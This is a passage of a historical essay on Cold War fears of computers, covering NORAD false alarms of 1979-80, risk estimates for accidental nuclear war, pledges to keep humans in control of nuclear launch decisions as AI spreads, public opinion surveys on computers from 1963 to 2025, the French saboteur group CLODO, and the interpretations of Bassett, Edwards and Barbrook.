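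A simplified version shows how much the time to decide matters. The Senate figures imply about eight possible threats a month. Suppose that officers resolve each one in a minute on average, and that the chance of an alarm lasting more than *t* minutes is e^−*t*. If they have eight minutes to decide, the chance that at least one alarm in a month-long crisis outlasts the deadline is about 0.3 per cent. If they have four, it is about 14 per cent, some fifty times higher.

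The one-minute average is invented, and if anyone has measured the true figure, it is secret. An unresolved alarm also does not start a war by itself, since a president may decide to wait. Such models are much more useful for comparing two policies than for predicting a war.

People often started from a yearly figure instead. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 40 years is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. This assumes that the years are independent and the rate is constant. Neither is quite true, because one bad year may lead to another and engineers repair faults. The result is similar if the danger is concentrated in crises. Four years at 10 per cent each and 36 with no risk give 34 per cent.

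The 1 per cent figure is the weak part, because nobody has derived it from anything. The historical record can rule out high figures but not 1 per cent. If the yearly chance had been 10 per cent since missile-warning radars began work in 1960, the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would have been about one in a thousand. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been roughly one in two.

### What the safeguards proved

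Officials replied that none of the alarms had led to a launch. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system "corrects errors before they cascade" and was designed to let people override the machine. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had come nowhere near war in June 1980. They thought SAC had been right to start the bombers' engines, since the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. Borning, a critic of the system, also believed that the United States had been nowhere near a launch. A recent article in Warrior Maven calls the claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, and notes that no missile attack conference had ever met.

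This reply is correct for 1979 and 1980. The three separate checks it describes all worked. The sensors contradicted the computer, the officers noticed, and the procedures required them to confer before doing anything irreversible.

Sagan tested Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety*, asking whether the checks would have worked in worse circumstances. He searched the military archives for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and found alarms that hardly anyone had known about. On 28 October, the last morning of the crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba that would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. The officers at NORAD could not disprove the report in time and learned that it was false when nothing exploded. The operators had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon.

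The officers waited that morning to see whether the missiles would land, which a policy of launch on warning would not allow. NORAD mistook test data for an attack again 17 years later, which is hard to reconcile with the official account of a system that learns from its mistakes.

Sagan thought officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician because either could be replaced without admitting that the organisation was at fault. Much of the record from 1979 and 1980 supports him. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get one until after the November accident. Brown wrote that the November fault could not recur, but seven months later a different fault had the same effect. The repair made after 3 June failed on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater reported "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the officers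 could have recognised a real attack that followed. Brown also worried that officers who had dismissed many false alarms might one day dismiss a real warning.

There is also evidence that the safeguards work. Blair wrote in the 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but no longer set off alerts, so the repairs evidently did some good. In January 1995 Russian radar operators identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible submarine missile. Aides brought President Yeltsin the case from which he could authorise a launch, and he waited until the rocket came down in the sea. Relations between Russia and the United States were good that winter. In June 1980 they were poor because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the two countries were not in a military confrontation. The safeguards have an excellent record outside such confrontations but only a short record during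 them. People who cite the excellent record as proof that the safeguards would work in a confrontation are making the mistake about models that Smith described.

According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Minuteman missiles stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended. As of late 2026, about 400 of them can still be launched within minutes of an order.

### The professionals and the film

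In 1958 Berkeley had wanted his colleagues to organise. Some did in 1981, when researchers in Palo Alto, California, several of them at Xerox, started Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Smith and Borning were members, and CPSR organised the debate at MIT jointly with the university's computer scientists. Berkeley had wanted people to quit, while CPSR mainly offered the public expert criticism of particular systems. Its first target was a $600 million military programme for robot vehicles, pilots' assistants and computers to help manage battles. *Strategic Computing* (Ornstein, Smith and Suchman, 1985) criticised the programme seriously enough that the head of the responsible agency replied.

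One supporter, Clifford Johnson, sued, arguing that launch on warning left the president no time to decide and so unlawfully handed the president's powers and those of Congress to subordinates. The judges dismissed the case without deciding whether he was right. CPSR certainly helped make software a central issue in the argument over missile defence. Its effect on weapons or procedures is harder to show, and the repairs at NORAD came before CPSR existed.

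The Hollywood film *WarGames*, released on 3 June 1983, had a clearer effect, though on a different problem, the security of military computers. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. The Air Force has put the computer in charge of its missiles because too many crews refused to fire in a drill. Reagan saw the film that weekend and asked General John Vessey, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could break into the military's computers. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Vessey told Reagan a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought.

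In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive that gave the National Security Agency a leading part in securing federal computers. Congress disliked giving an intelligence agency such power over civilian systems and took much of it back in 1987. Members of Congress also cited the film when they wrote the first federal law against computer crime. These measures did not address the question the film began with, whether people or machines should fire the missiles. Campbell used the film to introduce that question in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (1985). He complained that both superpowers relied on everything working properly and nothing happening too early.

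### Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

The Soviet Union came closest to the film with Perimeter, a system it developed in the 1980s to retaliate if an American strike killed the leadership. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter would look for signs such as nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the missiles. Perimeter still left the last step to people and waited for explosions, so it was safer against a false alarm than launch on warning. Blair was still uneasy that so few people, relying on so much automation, would make the decision.

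As of late 2026 no treaty forbids a country to let artificial intelligence (AI) launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have made promises, and they cover different things:

- The United States said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar statements.
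- In December 2024 an American law made it national policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action to carry out the president's decisions.
- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was China's first such statement with the United States.
- The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks in late 2025. It is not binding, and most of the nuclear-armed states did not support it.

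Russia has published no comparable promise. None of these commitments includes inspections, which would be difficult because a program that recommends a launch can be almost identical to one that orders it.

Governments can easily promise that a person will make the final decision, since none is known to want anything else. The events of 1979 and 1980 suggest examining the information that reaches that person. Officers caught those errors because they could compare NORAD's processed results with the raw reports from satellites and radars. Borning noticed in 1987 that the military wanted computers to merge such reports into a single picture, because there were too many for people to combine by hand. AI is well suited to that work. But an officer who sees only the merged picture has nothing to compare it with, and may approve a mistake that the officers of 1980 would have caught. Of the promises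 listed here, only the one from 2022 clearly covers this case, because it includes the word "informing", and any president can withdraw it.

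## How widely the fear was shared, and how historians explain it

Most of the people who predicted ruin worked with computers or wrote for a living, so their texts are weak evidence of what everyone else thought. Researchers began asking the public about computers in the early 1960s, but they measured less than one might expect. Wagman (1983) still complained, in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, that the literature on the subject was "primarily polemic".

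### Twenty years of surveys

In 1963 Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM, had interviewers read a series of statements about computers to about 3,000 American adults. In the results, which he published in 1970, he reported two sets of beliefs: that the computer was a beneficial tool, and that it was an "awesome thinking machine" that acted more or less on its own. The two were independent, so someone who expected computers to improve life was just as likely as anyone else to find them uncanny.

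Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* later reused statements from Lee and one other study, including "There's something exciting and fascinating about electronic brain machines" and "With these machines, the individual person will not count for very much anymore".

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), which represented the computing profession, and *Time* magazine sponsored a survey of about a thousand American adults. Slightly more than half thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, but an even larger share believed computers would improve life, according to *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987).

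Four years later *Creative Computing*, an American magazine for hobbyists and teachers, put similar statements to 843 people in the United States and Germany. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) compared some of the answers with those of 1971. Each cell below gives the percentage who agreed, then the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | 1971, US adults | 1975, adults | 1975, young people |
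| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person today cannot escape the influence of computers | About 92 / 4 | 92 / 4 | 67 / 18 |
| Computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number | 54 / 40 | 37 / 50 | 40 / 31 |
| Computers isolate people by preventing normal social interactions among users | – | 19 / 63 | 21 / 43 |
| Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | – | 63 / 16 | 40 / 29 |
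| Computers are beyond the understanding of the typical person | – | 25 / 62 | 31 / 49 |

Three of these statements touch on warnings that became prominent a few years later. Only about a fifth of each age group agreed with a statement similar to Stevens's fear of isolation. Rosenberg's complaint about incomprehensible systems had somewhat more support, though she meant the people who ran the systems as much as the typical person. Young people were much less confident than adults about jobs.

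The fall from 54 to 37 per cent on dehumanisation, which Creative Computing called a positive shift, could easily be due entirely to a change in who answered. About a third of the people in the 1975 survey had training or experience in computing, and the magazine did not draw a random sample of either country. Ahl also wrote that young people made up 36 per cent of the sample, but the magazine's table lists 543 of them out of 843, or 64 per cent.

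### The Australian students

Perry Morrison repeated Lee's study with students at the University of New England, in rural New South Wales, and published the results in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1983. The students worried about job losses, dehumanisation, the reliability of computers and how much power the machines would have over people's lives. These worries explained the most variance in Morrison's survey, whereas the "beneficial tool" beliefs had explained the most in Lee's.

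The statistic doesn't show that worry had overtaken hope. Both men used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. The factor that explains the most variance is the largest such group, and its size depends partly on which questions the researcher asked. It doesn't measure how many people are worried. If every student had strongly agreed that computers destroy jobs, the answers to that question would not have varied, and it could not have contributed to any factor.

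Noble and O'Connor questioned users of a new computerised library catalogue at the same university in April 1984 and kept 271 sets of answers. Distrust was again the largest factor, with 17.9 per cent of the variance against 13.9 per cent for positive acceptance, but the average respondent rejected most of the distrustful statements. On a scale that apparently ran from 1 for strong agreement to 7 for strong disagreement, the claim that the individual would no longer count for much averaged 5.5, and the claim that computers had minds of their own averaged 5.7. People tended to agree that computers could serve evil purposes in the wrong hands (3.1), and agreed more strongly that computers would free people for more interesting work (2.7). About 96 per cent accepted the catalogue. Respondents answered at the catalogue terminal, so the survey missed anyone who avoided computers altogether.

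Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed since Lee's survey. They may have, but he was comparing students at one Australian university with adults across the United States twenty years earlier.

Reese and colleagues had a better sample, 1,076 Texans interviewed by telephone between February and May 1984. Fifty-two per cent agreed that the government would be able to use new communication technology to invade people's privacy, and 69 per cent thought it essential for everyone to know about computers. Answers to the five questions were only loosely related, so someone who was pessimistic about privacy might be optimistic about the rest. Older people were generally more pessimistic than younger people, whereas Ahl's survey had found the opposite.

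### Unease and the end of civilisation

None of these researchers seems to have asked whether computers would end civilisation. "Treating everyone as a number" is an everyday complaint, and a person can agree with it and still expect society to last for centuries. To learn how many people shared Parslow's belief, a pollster would have had to ask how likely they thought a collapse was and how soon they expected it, but the questions included no probabilities or dates.

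Many people both welcomed computers and were uneasy about them. In a late-1970s survey by the pollster Louis Harris, 60 per cent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life and slightly more than half thought they threatened privacy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*. Even if the second figure was only 51 per cent, at least 11 per cent of respondents must have held both opinions.

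Some commentators dismissed people who disliked technology as irrational. La Porte, who commissioned a survey on technology in 1972 and was later one of the Berkeley researchers who answered Perrow, objected to this charge. He pointed out that calling people irrational did not explain their hostility or show whether it was justified.

Recent polls on artificial intelligence are tempting to set beside these. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent felt both equally. Fifty per cent looks close to the 54 per cent of 1971, but the questions differ too much for a comparison:

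- Pew made people weigh concern against excitement. In 1971 they could agree that computers dehumanised society and also say that computers improved life.
- Agree-or-disagree statements tend to inflate agreement, because some people agree with whatever the interviewer reads out.
- Most people in 1971 had never touched a computer and knew it through their bills. Many of Pew's respondents had used a chatbot.

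A YouGov poll in the same year came much closer to the question nobody had asked in the 1970s. About four in ten Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. They didn't necessarily expect this to happen, since it is reasonable to worry about a disaster that has even one chance in a hundred.

### Electronic brains and Orwell at school

The "electronic brain" in Lee's questionnaire dated from February 1946, when the American army and the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator. As they watched, it calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, less time than the shell would have taken to land. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, collected 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from that year and the next. Headline writers called the machine a magic brain, a wizard and a mathematical Frankenstein.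 Martin thought the people in the published photographs, small figures moving about in a room of wires and lights, looked like the machine's servants. The London *Times* printed a letter from the British physicist Douglas Hartree protesting against the phrase "electronic brain", but British newspapers kept using it.

Martin argued that such headlines shaped public opinion for decades. Her evidence covers what editors printed, and she infers the lasting effect on readers from it. The wording of Lee's survey gives her some support, since he asked about "electronic brain machines" in 1963 and probably expected people to recognise the phrase.

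By the 1970s schools were supplying another image of computers. Snyder, an analyst at the federal tax service, wrote in *Computer Abuse* that people knew computers as they knew submarines. Few had been inside one, but nearly everyone had a clear idea of one from books and films. The book was usually George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which many American high schools required. Snyder claimed that government offices were ending their ten-year plans in 1985 to avoid the date 1984, much as hotels skip the thirteenth floor. He thought people combined Orwell with their own experience of computers, such as a department store getting their account wrong for fourteen months running, and came to imagine a powerful servant that was both stupid and malicious.

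Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* contains no computers. The Party watches people through two-way television screens and relies on informers and the Thought Police. Readers made the connection to computers themselves, probably because the databank had become the obvious way to keep a file on everybody.

Magazines for computer enthusiasts also covered the dangers, but on a smaller scale. Creative Computing's *The Computer Threat to Society* (1976) warned about embezzlement by bank staff, billing errors, election forecasts that might sway voters, and supermarkets that stopped putting prices on packets. It also described how a telephone company sent a kind letter and a new cheque to a woman whose grandson had eaten her interest cheque, a courtesy that a Chicago newspaper thought unusual enough to report.

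The popular image of computers changed quickly once people could buy one. Aimee Morrison (2004), in *Becoming the Universal Machine*, dates the change to the early 1980s. IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981, with advertisements featuring Charlie Chaplin's Little Tramp, and in January 1983 *Time* named the personal computer its "Machine of the Year". Morrison argues that the personal computer's friendly image was defined in contrast to the older one of a distant mainframe that only a priesthood of experts could approach. The older image persisted alongside the new one, as in *WarGames*, released in the summer of 1983. Parslow was making his case to the public while many people were choosing a computer for their children.

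### CLODO

A small group in and around Toulouse turned to sabotage. It called itself the Comité liquidant ou détournant les ordinateurs (roughly, the "committee for liquidating or hijacking computers"), or CLODO, which is French slang for a tramp. In April 1980 the group broke into the Toulouse offices of two computer companies, Philips and CII-Honeywell-Bull, and burned programs and files. In January 1983 it bombed a government computer centre outside the city, and later that year it set fire to the offices of Sperry, an American manufacturer. Its members are not known to have hurt anyone, and the police never caught them.

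CLODO's members claimed in their statements to work in data processing. They wrote that the powerful used computers to exploit people, keep files on them and repress them. This resembles the police state Parslow described, but Parslow thought computers would bring down the existing order, while CLODO attacked them for supporting it. The actions of a few saboteurs in one city are also no evidence of how many people in France agreed with them.

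### Bassett, Edwards and Barbrook

In *Anti-computing*, Bassett (2021) studies hostility to computers as something that recurs. People object, the objection fades or computing expands around it, and a later generation raises much the same objection "as if new". For example, she says that alarm about state surveillance, which people attribute to new methods of collecting data, also draws on at least thirty years of earlier fears about databanks. She regards outright hostility as fairly rare and seldom lasting, but wants to recover its history because accounts of computing as steady progress leave it out.

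Bassett's evidence is a set of detailed cases, including Weizenbaum's reaction to ELIZA and the papers of Harvey Matusow, a former FBI informer who founded an International Society for the Abolition of Data Processing Machines. She also interviewed Alice Mary Hilton, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, shortly before Hilton's death. Such cases are good for showing how an argument returns but cannot show how common it was, especially since Bassett chose people who objected.

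In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards argues that American Cold War strategy shaped computers, including their design, and that computers made much of that strategy possible. He also argues that computers encouraged officials to see the whole world as a single system that they could watch and control from a centre. His opening chapter, *We Defend Every Place*, describes Operation Igloo White, which ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost about $1 billion a year. The Air Force scattered sensors disguised as twigs and animal droppings along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. When a sensor picked up an engine or the smell of urine, computers in Thailand worked out where the target was heading and guided jets to it, sometimes also releasing the bombs. This usually took no more than five minutes.

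The Air Force claimed to have destroyed over 35,000 trucks. Senate staff noted that the claim for a single year exceeded the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with tape recordings of engines and bags of urine. Edwards therefore treats centralised control as partly real and partly an illusion. If he is right, people who imagined the computer as an all-seeing commander had accepted the military's own claims about it.

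The chapter also quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld, who says American command became so centralised after 1945 partly because of a wish, in the 1950s, for foolproof controls that would prevent an accidental nuclear war. The fear Pickering voiced was therefore a reason for building more of the electronic command systems he distrusted.

*Imaginary Futures* (Barbrook, 2007) is more about promises than warnings. Barbrook's parents took him to the New York World's Fair in 1964, when he was seven. Forty years later, he noticed that writers on computers were still promising the same future, with thinking machines and an "information society" always a couple of decades away. He traces both ideas to Cold War America, where they helped to persuade people that the future belonged to the American system. He argues that such forecasts work by making a machine matter for what a later model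 might do, regardless of what it can do now. He has a personal stake in this history because his father, a pro-American political scientist, spent the year of the fair at MIT on an exchange scheme that American intelligence paid for.

### Where they conflict

Bassett and Barbrook would disagree about a book like George's *Machine takeover*. Bassett takes hostility to computers seriously as dissent. Barbrook complains that French critics of the computer age, such as Jean-François Lyotard, accepted the salesmen's forecasts and merely disliked them. The same charge fits George well, because his fear depended on the sort of promise Barbrook describes. He mistakenly believed that intelligent machines only needed to be assembled. Weizenbaum is a better case for Bassett, because his alarm came from watching people use a program that already worked.

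Barbrook's claim that predictions serve political ends applies to warnings as well as promises. The Triple Revolution committee wanted a guaranteed income, Jenkins led a union that wanted to organise office workers, and McCorduck and Feigenbaum wanted a national programme. But people with a motive are sometimes right, and some who gave warnings, like Pickering, had no obvious motive beyond the danger itself. Part of the future that Barbrook described as repeatedly promised has also arrived since he wrote in 2007. A machine that could discuss almost anything in fluent English was then still only a promise, as it had been at the World's Fair, but students now use such machines for homework.

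Edwards explains the nuclear warnings much better than either of the others. They cluster around 1958 and again between 1979 and 1987, when relations between the superpowers were mostly bad, and they concern the machines he writes about. Popular films also fit his account. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* lists *Fail-Safe*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Colossus* among those made between 1964 and 1970, in the years of the hydrogen bomb and the electronic battlefield. The surveys don't help test his explanation, because the published questions concern work, privacy and daily life, not missiles. Command and control had little to do with the British alarm about jobs, which followed the microprocessor and a rise in unemployment, or with the Australian students' worries about work and dehumanisation.

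If the Cold War had been the main source of the fear, it should have faded after 1991. It may have done so for some years, but the Cold War can't easily explain the 2025 polls. They better fit Bassett's account of a fear that comes back, a pattern Mabry and Sharplin had already complained of in 1986. It is harder to show that people forgot the earlier warnings. Rosenberg cited Wiener, Minsky and Weizenbaum at length in 1980, so at least some of those who wrote warnings knew who had written the previous ones. Describing the fear as recurrent also doesn't explain what sets it off.
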